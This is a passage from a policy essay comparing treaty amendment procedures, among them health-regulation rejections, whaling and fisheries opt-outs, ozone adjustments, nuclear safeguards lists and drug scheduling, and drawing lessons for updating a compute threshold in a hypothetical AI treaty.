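The United States rejected the amendments for political reasons. In a joint statement published by HHS, the US health department, on 18 July, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Marco Rubio, the secretaries of health and state, objected that the amendments expanded the WHO's role in emergencies. They called the wording vague and said it threatened free speech, privacy and national control of health policy. They also pointed out that the amendments would have bound the United States despite its withdrawal from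 the WHO. A state can be a party to the Regulations without being a WHO member, so a government leaving the organisation still had to reject the amendments to avoid new duties.

Seven of the eleven refusals instead came from states that had not finished their domestic procedures: Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, the Netherlands and the Philippines. Several praised the amendments while rejecting them. According to the German Federal Ministry of Health's *Bundestag adopts amendment of the International Health Regulations*, Germany's constitution requires legislation before such amendments can bind the country. If Germany had not refused, the amendments would have bound it before its parliament had finished voting.

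This kind of refusal is sensible because a government can withdraw a rejection at any time, but a rejection that arrives after the deadline has no effect. An undecided government therefore loses little by refusing now and accepting later. SOLAS, by contrast, discourages objections, because a failed objection exposes the objector's ships to closer inspection.

The shorter objection period probably explains why some of the seven objected. Germany, for example, was no longer among the states outside the amendments listed in *Update from the World Health Organization*, which Shideed and Barragán Montes presented to aviation officials some time after December 2025. But the Netherlands, still on the old timetable, had until 19 March 2026 to refuse, and it rejected the amendments more than a year early because it did not expect to finish by that date. Ten months was enough for the United Kingdom,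 whose ministers told Parliament that they had used the time for a domestic review and then let all the amendments take effect.

The Regulations already gave a state up to twelve more months to carry out an amendment if it declared, within the objection period, that it could not change its laws before the amendment entered into force. Croatia, Cyprus, France, Hungary, Ireland, Latvia, Malta and South Africa asked for this extension. It did not help a government such as Brazil's, because a state that takes the extension is still bound by the amendment while it delays carrying it out. A treaty could deal with this by letting a government suspend an amendment while its parliament decides, but the suspension would need an end date so that governments could not use it as a second way to refuse.

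A state that only speaks against an amendment at the Assembly is still bound by it. Health Policy Watch reports that when the Assembly adopted the 2024 amendments, Slovakia dissociated itself from the decision, while Russia and Argentina reserved the right to decide for themselves whether to apply them. Argentina later formally rejected them. Russia did not, and Shideed and Barragán Montes do not list it among the thirteen states outside the amendments: nine that had rejected only the 2024 amendments and the four still on the old timetable. The amendments bound the other 184 parties.

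### Why refusing everything is easier than refusing a part

A state can reject a whole health amendment more easily than part of one. Under the Regulations, partial rejection counts as a reservation, which must not conflict with their object and purpose. The other parties have three months to object. If at least a third of them do, the Director-General asks the state to reconsider, and the Health Assembly can then refuse the reservation by majority vote. If it does, the amendment does not enter into force for that state until the state withdraws the reservation.

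A state that rejects the whole package need not give reasons, and its decision is not reviewed. The drafters may have wanted to stop states from keeping only the parts of a bargain that suited them, but a government with one serious complaint can avoid an argument by rejecting everything. For a compute threshold, this would matter most if the parties bundled the threshold with other changes, such as new inspection rules. If they voted on each change separately, a state could reject one and still accept the others.

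The thirteen states outside the 2024 amendments still have the older duties. They must report serious outbreaks to the WHO, and the Director-General can still declare the existing kind of international emergency. But if the Director-General declares a pandemic emergency, some parties will not have accepted that level of alert. It is also unclear whether states that rejected the amendments can sit on the new committee that oversees the Regulations, which is open to "all States Parties". These are real nuisances, but Italy's refusal does not stop France from detecting or reporting an outbreak.

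### Norway and the whaling moratorium

Opt-outs do more damage to catch limits, because several countries hunt the same animals. The International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling, signed in 1946, has a schedule of hunting rules that the International Whaling Commission can amend by three-quarters of the votes cast. An amendment takes effect 90 days after the Commission notifies governments of it. If any government objects in that time, the others get at least another 90 days to object, and the amendment then binds every government that has not objected.

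The extra time protects states from being bound by a rule that their competitors have escaped, but it also means that one objection can lead to others. A whaling nation willing to stop if its rivals stopped had good reason to wait and see what they did.

In July 1982 the Commission voted by 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set all commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985/86 season. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected. Peru soon withdrew its objection, and Japan did the same after the United States threatened its access to American fishing grounds. The Soviet Union kept its objection but stopped commercial whaling in 1987, and Russia has not resumed it.

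Norway also kept its objection. It stopped commercial whaling after the 1987 season and resumed in 1993, setting its own quotas for minke whales. Norwegian whalers took 736 in 2014, the most in any year since they resumed, and roughly 16,000 in total between 1993 and 2024. Because of the objection, all these catches were lawful under the convention, even though its other members had agreed to a limit of zero.

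Norway's whaling under its objection has done little harm to the recovery of whale populations, since recent estimates put the minke population it hunts at over 100,000 and its yearly catch at less than one per cent of that. But if the moratorium was meant to end commercial whaling, the objection left a permanent exception. The objection also kept Norway inside the Commission. Japan, which no longer had an objection to rely on, hunted for decades under the convention's exemption for scientific research, then left the Commission in 2019 and openly resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

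### Quotas in the Northwest Atlantic

The Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization (NAFO) manages fishing in international waters off eastern Canada. Under its original 1978 convention, a member had 60 days to object to a quota, and other members could then object too, much as in whaling. If a majority of members objected, the quota bound nobody. Otherwise it bound every member except the objectors, who could set their own quotas and did not have to give reasons.

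The European Community did this repeatedly from the mid-1980s, particularly after Spain and Portugal, which had large distant-water fleets, joined in 1986. Some of the fish stocks concerned later collapsed, and in 1992 Canada closed its largest cod fishery. The objections cannot fully explain the closure, because Canada's own boats had taken most of that cod.

The effect of opting out is easier to measure in the 1995 dispute over Greenland halibut. Annual catches were between about 47,000 and 63,000 tonnes from 1990 to 1994, and NAFO set a total limit of 27,000 tonnes for 1995. In February its members voted 6 to 5 to give Canada 16,300 tonnes and the European Union 3,400. The European Union objected and set itself a quota of 18,630 tonnes. If it had caught that amount and every other member had caught its full share, the total would have been 42,230 tonnes, 56 per cent over the limit.

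Canada did not accept this outcome, and on 9 March 1995 its patrol vessels fired warning shots and seized a Spanish trawler, the *Estai*, in international waters. Canada and the European Union settled in April. The EU got a larger share than the original vote had given it, and both accepted stricter enforcement, including an observer on every vessel. Catches were between 15,000 and 20,000 tonnes a year from 1995 to 1998.

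The settlement changed both the shares and the policing, so the fall in catches cannot be credited to the end of the objection alone. But a fishing quota divides up a fixed amount, so any fish that one fleet takes beyond its share must come from the others' catches or from the stock. Norway's whaling added a small amount to a catch of nearly zero, whereas the European Union's objection covered a quota equal to more than two-thirds of the whole limit.

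Some of the trouble also came from the vote itself, in which a majority of one gave the largest fishing power in the dispute about an eighth of the catch. When states can easily object, a majority is tempted to adopt decisions like this because it does not have to persuade the minority first.

### Making objectors give reasons

Later fisheries treaties kept the opt-out but restricted it. The most developed example is the convention of the South Pacific Regional Fisheries Management Organisation, which came into force in 2012. A member that objects to a decision must do so within 60 days and explain why in detail. The only permitted grounds are that the decision unjustifiably discriminates against the member or conflicts with the convention or other relevant international law. The member must also adopt an alternative measure with equivalent effect.

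A panel of three experts then reviews the objection. If it finds the objection unjustified, the objector must comply with the decision or start formal dispute proceedings. A government can therefore no longer reject a quota merely because it wants to catch more.

Russia used this procedure almost immediately. Early in 2013 the organisation's Commission set a limit of 360,000 tonnes for jack mackerel in the international waters it manages and divided it largely according to each member's 2010 catch. Russia had reported about 41,000 tonnes for that year, but other members did not accept that the factory ship *Lafayette*, which accounted for most of that figure, had caught the fish itself. The Commission gave Russia no share. Russia objected on 19 April and proposed a limit of 19,944 tonnes for itself.

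The panel reported on 5 July, eleven weeks later. It found that the decision to give Russia no share of the catch discriminated unjustifiably against Russia but did not break the convention or other international law. It also rejected Russia's alternative, because catching nearly 20,000 tonnes on top of the agreed limit would not have had an equivalent effect. It proposed that Russia instead fish only the part of the 360,000 tonnes that the other members were not going to use. The Commission gave Russia a share the following year.

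This was a much better outcome than in 1995. Russia had a fair complaint, the total limit survived, and no shots were fired. The procedure does not automatically favour objectors. When Ecuador objected to its jack mackerel quota in 2018, another panel found no unjustifiable discrimination. But two early cases in one fishery are a small record, and both disputes were over a modest part of the total limit. A panel might have less influence over a state that wanted most of it.

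NAFO's members agreed on a similar reform in 2007, which requires a member that opts out to give its reasons and alternative measures, and provides for a panel on request. The reform came into force only in May 2017 because the change to their convention needed explicit acceptance. Drafters who want to limit opt-outs would do well to put the limits in the original treaty.

A panel for an AI treaty would need a standard for comparing alternatives. The fisheries panel could add up tonnes of fish, but a state that refused a lower compute threshold might claim that its own system of testing models was just as protective. The AI panel would then have to judge the quality of that testing as well as the threshold.

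### New chemicals, and parties that must say yes

The Stockholm Convention of 2001 restricts persistent organic pollutants, toxic chemicals that break down slowly and build up in living things. The parties add chemicals to its annexes by consensus or, failing that, by a three-quarters vote. Each party can choose in advance whether its silence will count as accepting a new listing. Unless it has chosen otherwise, a party has a year from the depositary's notice to opt out, and if it does nothing, the listing binds it when the year ends.

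On joining, however, a state may declare that no new listing will bind it until it formally ratifies that listing. About twenty parties have made this declaration, including Australia, Canada, China, India, Russia and South Korea. Tacit acceptance of new listings therefore does not apply to these parties, which include several of the world's largest chemical producers.

The two groups can be compared on the nine chemicals that the parties listed in May 2009. The listings took effect for the silent parties on 26 August 2010 and for China in March 2014, about three and a half years later. India's cabinet approved ratification for seven chemicals, five of them listed in 2009, only in October 2020. The comparison gives an idea of how long a large producer can take when a listing doesn't bind it until it acts. It is not a clean test of the two rules, because a government that expects difficulty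 with new listings is more likely to make the declaration.

A delay of this kind does not ruin the treaty, because each country that stops making or using a pollutant reduces the total, whatever India does. But factories in a country that has not accepted a listing can keep supplying its own market, and these chemicals travel long distances in air and water, so the harm still crosses borders. Without the declaration, China and India probably would not have joined the convention at all.

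In an AI treaty, the same option would appeal most to the states whose participation mattered most. If the states with the largest AI developers all declared that amendments would bind them only with their express acceptance, tacit acceptance would update the threshold only in countries where few developers would ever reach it.

### Does it matter which answer is the default?

Galbraith (2013), in *Treaty Options*, argues that a state can end up in a different position depending on whether it has to opt in or opt out, even though sending a notice takes almost no effort. She compared observations of how states use reservations and similar treaty choices with ideas from behavioural economics, which studies how people's decisions depart from simple self-interest. She concludes that the way a treaty frames a choice strongly affects what states choose, and that the usual theory of states as rational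 actors does not explain this effect.

Part of her evidence concerns clauses that let the International Court of Justice decide disputes under a treaty. Some cover only states that opt in, and others cover every party that does not opt out. Climate Home News' *Why legal form matters at international climate negotiations* reports her finding that only a small percentage of states accept the court's jurisdiction when they have to opt in. Under the 1992 climate convention, a state must declare that it accepts the court, and only a handful of nearly 200 parties have done so. The 2000 convention against organised crime sends disputes to the court unless a state declares otherwise when it joins, and most of its parties have made no such declaration.

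This fits what shipping's experience suggests about silence, but it is weaker evidence for amendments than it looks. Negotiators may write an opt-out clause when most governments are already willing to accept the court, and an opt-in clause when they are not. The clause would then reflect governments' views as much as it shapes them.

A dispute clause is also easy to ignore, because most parties will never use it. But a new quota or threshold imposes costs from a known date, and the companies that would have to pay them will make sure their government notices. Canada's conduct before it seized the *Estai* shows how a state can drop a default once the question matters to it. Canada had long accepted the International Court's jurisdiction in general terms. In May 1994, as it prepared to act against foreign trawlers, it filed a new declaration excluding disputes over its fisheries enforcement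 in the NAFO area. Spain sued over the seizure, and in 1998 the court held that it had no jurisdiction.

The default probably has the most influence on governments that are indifferent or slow, which are the majority in most treaties, but even there it has limits. The seven governments that rejected the health amendments for procedural reasons could not let the deadline pass, because their own law did not allow silence to bind them.

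### When one refusal is enough to defeat a rule

A single opt-out matters more when much of the regulated activity takes place in the objecting state, and when the other parties no longer gain from following the rule without that state. A country that refuses a new form of vaccination certificate mainly inconveniences its own travellers. If a country with a large fishing fleet refuses its quota, its fleet takes fish that other countries have left in the sea, which gives those countries a reason to stop limiting their own catch.

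The effect of opting out of a compute threshold would depend on how many large models the state trains. Suppose the parties lowered the threshold for safety testing and one state opted out. If it had no data centres able to train a model above the new threshold, its refusal would make no practical difference until someone built one. If half of all large models came from that state, the new threshold would cover only the other half. Developers elsewhere would also object to bearing costs that their main competitors avoided, and some could move their training there, as shipowners re-register ships under another flag. The other parties could still keep untested models out of their own markets or impose trade measures.

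The parties would have no such fallback with a ban on training runs above a certain size. A single capable state could opt out and lawfully exceed the limit. Requiring reasons and review by a panel would discourage weak objections, but if the panel upheld an objection, the state could still exceed the limit unless its alternative measure had to be equivalent in effect. For a prohibition, the parties would do better to negotiate longer over each new number and then allow no opt-out from it.

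## No right to opt out: ozone, safeguards and drug control

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer, has worked without opt-outs for more than thirty years. When its parties tighten the limits on a chemical they already control, the new limits bind even a party that spoke against them. Nuclear safeguards and drug control have similar procedures, in which a body of 35 states decides for all the parties on safeguards and a body of 53 states does so on drugs. Governments have used the ozone procedure at seven meetings and the drug procedure in most recent years, but they have never used the nuclear one.

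### How the ozone parties change a limit

The protocol limits how much of each group of chemicals a party may produce and consume in a year. Governments multiply the tonnage of each chemical by its ozone-depleting potential, which is the damage it does relative to the same weight of CFC-11, and add the results. A party can therefore start by cutting whichever chemicals in a group are easiest to replace.

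Article 2(9) lets the parties adjust the limits and these multipliers. Under the original text of *Article 2*, published by the United Nations Environment Programme, the parties must base any adjustment on the assessments that Article 6 requires at least every four years. For these assessments, expert panels report on the science, the environmental effects, and the available technology and its cost. The secretariat sends out a proposal at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. The parties must make every effort to reach consensus and may vote only "as a last resort". The depositary then notifies them of the decision, which binds every party six months after that notice unless the decision sets another date.

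A government consents to later adjustments when it joins the protocol, so they bind it whether or not it objects to them. This is not tacit acceptance in the strict sense, because there is no objection period.

The rules for the last-resort vote have changed once. In 1987 an adjustment needed the support of two-thirds of the parties voting, and those in favour had to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals. Like the tonnage test in shipping, this protected the biggest users. In London in 1990, the parties adopted an amendment that replaced the consumption test. Under UNEP's text of the amendment, the two-thirds must now include a majority of the developing countries voting (the "Article 5 parties", which have later deadlines) and a majority of the other parties voting.

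Today the second test mainly protects the richer countries. The protocol has 198 parties, about 148 of them developing countries. If every party voted, 67 votes against an adjustment would defeat it under the two-thirds rule, so the developing countries could block one without any special protection. The other 50 or so parties are too few to do that, but under the double majority they need only about 25 votes. European Union members make up roughly half of those 50.

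The 1987 text also made cuts the default. Under Article 2(4), consumption of the main CFCs had to fall to half its 1986 level from mid-1998 unless two-thirds of the parties voting, representing two-thirds of consumption, decided otherwise. Governments that wanted the cut therefore did not need to win a vote. Nobody tested this rule, because in 1990 the parties agreed to end the use of these chemicals.

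### Seven rounds of adjustments

UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists fourteen sets of adjustments, which the parties adopted at seven meetings.

| Meeting | Adopted | In force | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | June 1990 | March 1991 | CFCs to end by 2000, instead of falling by half |
| Copenhagen | November 1992 | September 1993 | Developed countries to end CFCs by 1996 |
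| Vienna | December 1995 | August 1996 for most changes | Lower limit on HCFCs; an end date for methyl bromide, a pesticide |
| Montreal | September 1997 | June 1998 | Developed countries to end methyl bromide by 2005 instead of 2010 |
| Beijing | December 1999 | July 2000 | Tighter limits on production to supply developing countries |
| Montreal | September 2007 | May 2008 | HCFCs to end about ten years earlier |
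| Quito | November 2018 | June 2019 | New exceptions for a few uses of HCFCs |

The parties are not known to have used the fallback vote. They adopted all seven rounds by consensus, so the rule that a decision binds a dissenting party has never been applied to a formal dissent. The rule may still have influenced the talks, since a government that held out knew the others could outvote it.

Adjustments have made large changes as well as small ones. The first round turned a 50 per cent cut into a ban. At Vienna, the parties lowered one HCFC figure from 3.1 to 2.8 per cent and methyl bromide's ozone-depleting potential from 0.7 to 0.6, according to UNEP's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*. The methyl bromide change altered how much each tonne counted towards the limit. The parties can also use adjustments to relax a rule, as they did at Quito, where they allowed small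 amounts of HCFCs for existing fire-fighting equipment, for making rocket engines and for treating burns.

Every round of adjustments came into force seven to ten months after adoption. The parties adopted one at Quito on 9 November 2018, and the depositary sent notice of it 42 days later, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (2018). It took effect on 21 June 2019. Proposals must also circulate for six months before adoption, which brings the total to a little over thirteen months. If the appropriate compute threshold halves every year, as assumed for the other treaties, the threshold would by then be just over twice as high as it should be, compared with four times under the fastest SOLAS timetable.

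### One family of chemicals by adjustment, another by ratification

Under Article 2(10), the parties can add a new chemical only by amending the protocol, not by adjustment, and the amendment binds only the governments that ratify it. The parties' treatment of two families of refrigerants illustrates the difference. HCFCs replaced CFCs and do less harm to the ozone layer. HFCs, which often replaced HCFCs, do not destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases.

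HCFCs were already controlled substances by 2007, so the parties could speed up their phase-out by adjustment. Developing countries had been due to freeze consumption in 2016 and end it in 2040. The new schedule moved the freeze to 2013 and the end to 2030, apart from a small allowance for servicing old equipment. The parties adopted the change in September 2007, and it took effect on 14 May 2008 without any ratifications.

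Controlling HFCs required an amendment, which small island states first proposed in 2009. The parties adopted it in Kigali, Rwanda, on 15 October 2016. It needed twenty ratifications and could not take effect before 1 January 2019. The twentieth came in November 2017, so ratification did not delay the start. But when the amendment took effect, it bound only about 65 parties. China accepted it in June 2021, India in September 2021 and the United States in October 2022. By 2025, more than 160 of the 198 parties had joined.

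This comparison makes ratification look slower than it was in practice. The United States passed its own law to cut HFCs in December 2020, nearly two years before it ratified the Kigali Amendment. The seven years of argument before Kigali also had little to do with ratification. The parties can also adopt amendments by a two-thirds vote, but they kept negotiating until India, China and the Gulf states agreed.

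The 2007 adjustment also depended on earlier ratifications. A 1992 amendment introduced limits on HCFC consumption, and a 1999 amendment introduced limits on production. Later changes to these limits did not bind a party that had not ratified the relevant amendment. China, the largest producer, accepted the 1999 amendment only in 2010. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that virtually every party has now ratified all the amendments except Kigali, so adjustments to the limits on the older chemicals bind nearly all parties.

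A government therefore has to accept each new family of chemicals once, and cannot refuse later changes to the limits. The Kigali Amendment, as published on the Government of Canada's treaty website, follows the same pattern and adds global warming potentials, the multipliers used to compare greenhouse gases, to the figures that the parties may adjust. The United States and China will be bound by any future cut in their HFC limits without ratifying it. An adjustment has a firmer basis in the treaty than the parties' decisions on exemptions, which an American court declined to enforce in 2006.

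### The nuclear lists that nobody has updated

Under a system known as safeguards, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Many states have also signed an additional protocol, a separate agreement with the agency that gives its inspectors more information and access. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), 144 states had one in force at the end of June 2025.

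These agreements follow a model that the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors approved in May 1997. Annex I lists fifteen activities that a state must declare each year, such as making parts for the centrifuges that enrich uranium. Annex II lists specialised equipment and materials whose export a state must report every quarter.

Under Article 16.b, the Board may amend both lists on the advice of an expert working group open to any IAEA member. An amendment takes effect four months after the Board adopts it. Laura Rockwood, a former IAEA lawyer who helped draft the model, points out in VCDNP's *Virtual Report Rollout* that an amendment would apply to all additional protocols at once. The Board normally needs only a simple majority, so 18 governments could in theory change what 144 states must report.

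Negotiators chose this procedure because they expected to need it often. According to *Updating the Annexes to the IAEA Additional Protocol* (Goodman and Stern, 2023), some governments in 1996 wanted each state, or the IAEA's full membership, to approve changes. Others thought this would be too slow, and Belgium proposed the open working group as a compromise. The negotiators could not agree whether to list tritium, a form of hydrogen used in some nuclear weapons, so the chair left it out and noted that the Board could add disputed items later.

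The Board has never amended either list. Goodman and Stern report that nobody had formally proposed an amendment by 2023, and there is no sign of an amendment since. Annex II still reflects a list that the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, was using in 1994. The group has since revised its list thirteen times.

The annexes have gaps, though not all are serious. *The Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol* (Mayhew, 2023) gives twelve examples from a study of 38 technologies. Annex II does not mention electrorefiners, which some newer methods use to separate material from spent fuel. It also defines reactor coolant pumps by an American engineering standard that has since changed, so governments may report too many or too few of them. The lists may also be too long in places, since nuclear-grade graphite is now so widely available that inspectors may learn little from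 reports on it.

Legal difficulty cannot explain why the lists have not changed. One explanation is that the working group is expected to decide by consensus, which gives any government that joins it a good chance of stopping a change. Mayhew also warns that the longer the procedure goes unused, the more political using it becomes. Goodman and Stern find that governments now see a process meant to be simple as "a significant hurdle".

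Another reason may be that nobody has a duty under the additional protocol to propose an update to the lists, or even to review them. Before 1997, the IAEA had a voluntary scheme for reporting exports, with a similar list. The agency's staff proposed updates to that list in 1994 and 1996, and the Board approved both. The ozone treaty requires an assessment at least every four years, which regularly gives the parties new evidence to consider. Mayhew recommends that the Board hold regular reviews, which seems the right remedy. An AI treaty with a four-month procedure and no fixed date for review could easily end up with a threshold as old as these lists.

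### Drug control

Governments change the drug lists far more often. Two treaties, the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961 and the Convention on Psychotropic Substances of 1971, sort drugs into schedules that determine how strictly states must control them. Each has more than 180 parties. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a United Nations body of 53 elected states, decides what goes on the schedules.

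Under Article 3 of the 1961 convention, a party or the WHO can start the process. The WHO then assesses whether the substance resembles drugs already listed in its potential for abuse and the harm it causes. The Commission can order provisional controls on the substance before the WHO has finished. It may accept or decline the WHO's recommendation, but may not substitute a different schedule. It decides by a simple majority of those voting, and the decision binds each party when that party receives notice of it.

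A party that disagrees with the decision cannot opt out, but it has 90 days to ask the UN's Economic and Social Council, a political body of 54 states, to review it. The Council may confirm, alter or reverse the decision, which stays in force during the review.

The 1971 convention is less strict than the 1961 convention. The Commission needs the votes of two-thirds of all its members, or 36 votes, and may consider economic and social factors as well as the WHO's medical findings. A listing takes effect 180 days after the notice. Before then, a party can declare that exceptional circumstances prevent it from applying all the controls to a newly listed substance, and must give its reasons. This opt-out is only partial, because even for a drug on the strictest schedule, the party must still license manufacturers and traders, require prescriptions, control imports and exports, and punish violations.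 A party can also ask for a review, as under the 1961 convention.

The difference probably reflects who made the drugs. The 1961 treaty mainly covered opium, coca, cannabis and their products, much of which came from poorer countries. The 1971 treaty covered amphetamines, barbiturates and tranquillisers, which companies in Europe and North America sold in large quantities. Those companies' governments bargained for a higher majority and a way to soften new controls. Large AI models also come from valuable companies in a few powerful states, so the 1971 terms are a better guide than the 1961 terms to what those states would accept.

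Unlike the ozone parties, the Commission holds close votes. In December 2020 it removed cannabis from the 1961 convention's most restrictive schedule by 27 votes to 25, with one abstention. The change would have fallen nine votes short under the 1971 convention, which requires 36. The decision bound all the parties, but it is little evidence of whether a state would obey a rule it had voted against, because the decision relaxed a control and states may always keep stricter laws.

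### Why governments agreed to be bound

| Procedure | Who decides | Majority | When a change binds | Relief for a state that disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone adjustment | All parties | Consensus, or two-thirds with majorities in both groups | 6 months after notice | None |
| Safeguards lists | 35-member Board | Simple majority in law, usually consensus | 4 months after adoption | None |
| 1961 drug schedules | 53-member Commission | Simple majority of those voting | On receipt of notice | Review |
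| 1971 drug schedules | 53-member Commission | Two-thirds of members | 180 days after notice | Review or partial opt-out |

All these procedures cover a narrow subject, which seems to be the main reason governments accepted them without a right to opt out. A government that joined the Montreal Protocol knew which chemicals its partners could restrict further, and the parties have insisted on ratification whenever they added new ones. The drug treaties allow new substances to be added, but the decision depends on whether they resemble drugs already listed. The stakes were still high in both cases, including for CFC makers when the parties tightened the limits in 1990.

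The agreed measure helped the ozone talks because every government could work out how a proposed cut would affect its own industry. But the drug schedules and safeguards lists also have binding amendment procedures and no such measure, so it cannot have been essential to accepting one. An AI treaty would have FLOP as its unit, but the parties might still disagree about what to count, and changing that is different from changing the threshold.

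All three regimes provide for expert advice, but the ozone and drug lists have changed while the nuclear ones have stayed the same. The difference seems to be whether the experts have to report. The ozone panels work to a schedule and the WHO's experts meet regularly, but the IAEA's working group has never met because nobody has asked the Board to set it up.

Governments accepted the ozone procedure in Article 2(9) in 1987, three years before the Multilateral Fund was set up to pay the extra costs that developing countries face in complying. The fund therefore does not explain why governments accepted the procedure, but it probably explains much of what followed. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992, after richer countries had agreed to pay. In 2007 developing countries accepted an earlier phase-out of HCFCs together with a promise of stable and sufficient funding. Without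 that money, consensus would have been much harder to reach, and the parties might have had to test whether a vote could bind China or India.

A party may leave the Montreal Protocol on a year's notice once it has been subject to the basic CFC limits for four years, but none has done so. Leaving would be costly because the parties restrict trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty. In drug control, Bolivia left the 1961 convention at the start of 2012 and rejoined a year later with a reservation allowing people to chew coca leaf. Too few parties objected to block the reservation. A government can therefore sometimes create its own opt-out by leaving a treaty and rejoining with a reservation, if the treaty allows this.

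The ozone parties' habit of deciding by consensus also reassured governments, because a government that strongly opposed a cut could expect the others to keep negotiating. Chemical companies had a further reason to go along, because they could sell replacements for the products they were giving up. A company told to stop training AI models above a certain size might have no replacement to sell, and its government would have more reason to resist a rule it could not opt out of.

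## Whether silence is consent, and who decides at home

The usual justification for holding a government to an ozone limit it spoke against is that it agreed to be bound by such limits when it joined the protocol. Every procedure in which silence counts as acceptance relies on the same argument, that a state ratifying a treaty also ratifies its amendment clause and so consents in advance to changes made under that clause.

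### Consent given in advance

A state can limit its own future choices by treaty. In 1921 Germany refused to let the steamship *Wimbledon* through the Kiel Canal, although the Treaty of Versailles had opened the canal to foreign ships. Germany argued that its sovereign right to stay neutral in a foreign war came first. The Permanent Court of International Justice ruled against it in 1923, holding that a state exercises its sovereignty when it makes a binding commitment, even one that later restricts it. Agreeing now to accept rules that a treaty body will write later is arguably a commitment of this kind.

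The argument matters most where a state cannot opt out of a change, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol. Its only consent is then its original ratification, which may be decades old. Under SOLAS or the International Health Regulations, a government that dislikes a change can still refuse it.

Critics reply that nobody can agree to rules they could not have foreseen. A government that joined SOLAS in 1980 accepted a treaty about lifeboats, fire doors and radios. In 2002 the parties used tacit acceptance to add duties to protect ships and ports against terrorists. The parliaments that approved the treaty had probably never discussed such duties. Opponents of the carbon charge made a similar complaint when they asked for explicit acceptance in 2025.

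This objection is strong against a broad amendment clause but weak against a narrow one. A 2001 ruling by Germany's Federal Constitutional Court helps distinguish the two. The court held that the government did not need parliament's approval for NATO's new strategy, which added crisis operations beyond the defence of members' territory, because the strategy developed the treaty without amending it. But the court also said that a government may not take a treaty beyond the programme that parliament originally approved. By that standard, a lower limit on CFCs is easy to justify because the Montreal Protocol existed to reduce them, while the SOLAS security rules are much harder to justify.

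Some scholars doubt that formal consent explains much. Jutta Brunnée, in *COPing with Consent* (2002), pointed out that parties to environmental treaties were writing many of the detailed rules at their regular meetings, often without asking each state to ratify them. She argued that states' respect for these rules depends heavily on how they are made, including whether governments can take part and whether the rules fit the treaty's shared aims. If she is right, a legally valid amendment may still carry little weight with a government that had no real part in making it.

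Laurence Helfer was more concerned with whether states comply. His *Nonconsensual International Lawmaking* (2008) examines rules that bind states without their acceptance. Requiring consent lets states whose participation matters stay out, while dropping the requirement formally binds them but makes them less likely to comply. Helfer argues that this trade-off disappears for problems where each state is better off complying once the others do. For other problems, a binding vote does not remove the temptation to cheat.

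Later writers disagreed about how far states should move away from requiring consent. Andrew Guzman, in *Against Consent* (2012), argued that the consent requirement gives every state a veto and leaves many shared problems unsolved, so international law should rely on it less. Nico Krisch, in *The Decay of Consent* (2014), found that formal treaty-making had stayed largely consensual, but that when the need for consent got in their way, powerful states tended to work through informal groups or act alone. His finding suggests that requiring ratification for every change is risky, because states left out of an informal group have even less say than those that fail to object to an amendment.

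### Whether a silent state agrees

In 1962 the International Court of Justice held that Thailand had accepted a map that put the temple of Preah Vihear in Cambodia. Thailand had received the map half a century earlier and had not objected. The court cited a Latin maxim that a person who stays silent counts as consenting if he ought to have spoken and was able to. A treaty with an objection period makes it clear when a state ought to speak, but it is often less clear whether the state was able to.

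Maritime administrations have a growing amount to review. Abashidze (2025), in *The Mandatory Nature of International Maritime Organization Conventions*, writes that new conventions and technical standards have significantly expanded their responsibilities, and that they need to reorganise to keep up. (Abashidze wrongly states that an amendment fails only if all member states reject it.) Since 2016, administrations have also had to undergo IMO audits of how well they carry out its treaties. ICAO's audits found similar problems in aviation.

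No one seems to have measured how often a government stays silent because it has not read an amendment. The 2024 changes to the Health Regulations offer a rough indication. Of the 21 states that rejected them, made reservations or asked for more time, none was a low-income country, and South Africa was the only African one, although African states make up over a quarter of the parties. Poorer governments may have lacked the staff to respond, or they may have been content with the changes, because African governments had pressed for the provisions on equity and funding.

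A small state can still have access to expertise. The Marshall Islands has only about 40,000 people, but an American company runs its very large ship registry, and LISCR, also based in the United States, runs Liberia's. Such companies have strong reason to study each amendment closely. The state's silence is then informed, but the information comes from a business that earns its money from shipowners.

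Large administrations also fall behind. In the early 2020s the House of Lords committee that checks secondary legislation criticised Britain's transport department for its backlog of shipping amendments, which already bound the country but were not yet in British law. The backlog arose after acceptance, but a department still writing years of old amendments into law may also give new ones little attention.

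None of this changes the legal effect of silence, but a treaty body should hesitate to cite the number of silent states as a mandate.

### Who can object, and when parliament finds out

In most countries, ministers decide whether to object to an amendment. The main difference between countries is whether parliament hears about the amendment in time to stop it.

When the United States Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, it secured early notice of proposed additions to the treaty's schedules of chemicals. One of its 28 conditions requires the president to tell the Senate's foreign relations committee about a proposed addition within ten days of the OPCW's circulating it, and to report on its likely effects within sixty. The president must also consult the Senate on whether to object before the OPCW's Executive Council acts, but senators have no vote on the objection.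 The OPCW circulated the joint Novichok proposal on 25 October 2018, so notice was due by 4 November, more than five months before the objection period ended.

For other treaties, Congress has named the officials who decide. Under a 1980 law on pollution from ships, the Secretary of State can object to most changes to MARPOL's annexes after consulting the responsible agency. The agency must give its advice at least thirty days before the objection period closes. An objection to a whaling rule needs the agreement of the Secretary of Commerce, and neither kind of objection requires the Senate's approval.

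British law leaves more to ministers' discretion. Under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, they must lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying it, and the House of Commons can keep blocking ratification. The Act also covers treaty amendments, but only where the UK consents by a formal step, such as depositing an instrument of acceptance. Letting a deadline pass is not such a step, so the Act doesn't give Parliament notice of, or a vote on, amendments accepted that way.

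The House of Lords International Agreements Committee has pressed ministers about this gap, including in *Working Practices: One Year On* (2021). Ministers have answered that most important amendments need ratification, so they will reach Parliament anyway. This is not very reassuring for shipping or public health, where governments have made some of their most important changes without ratification.

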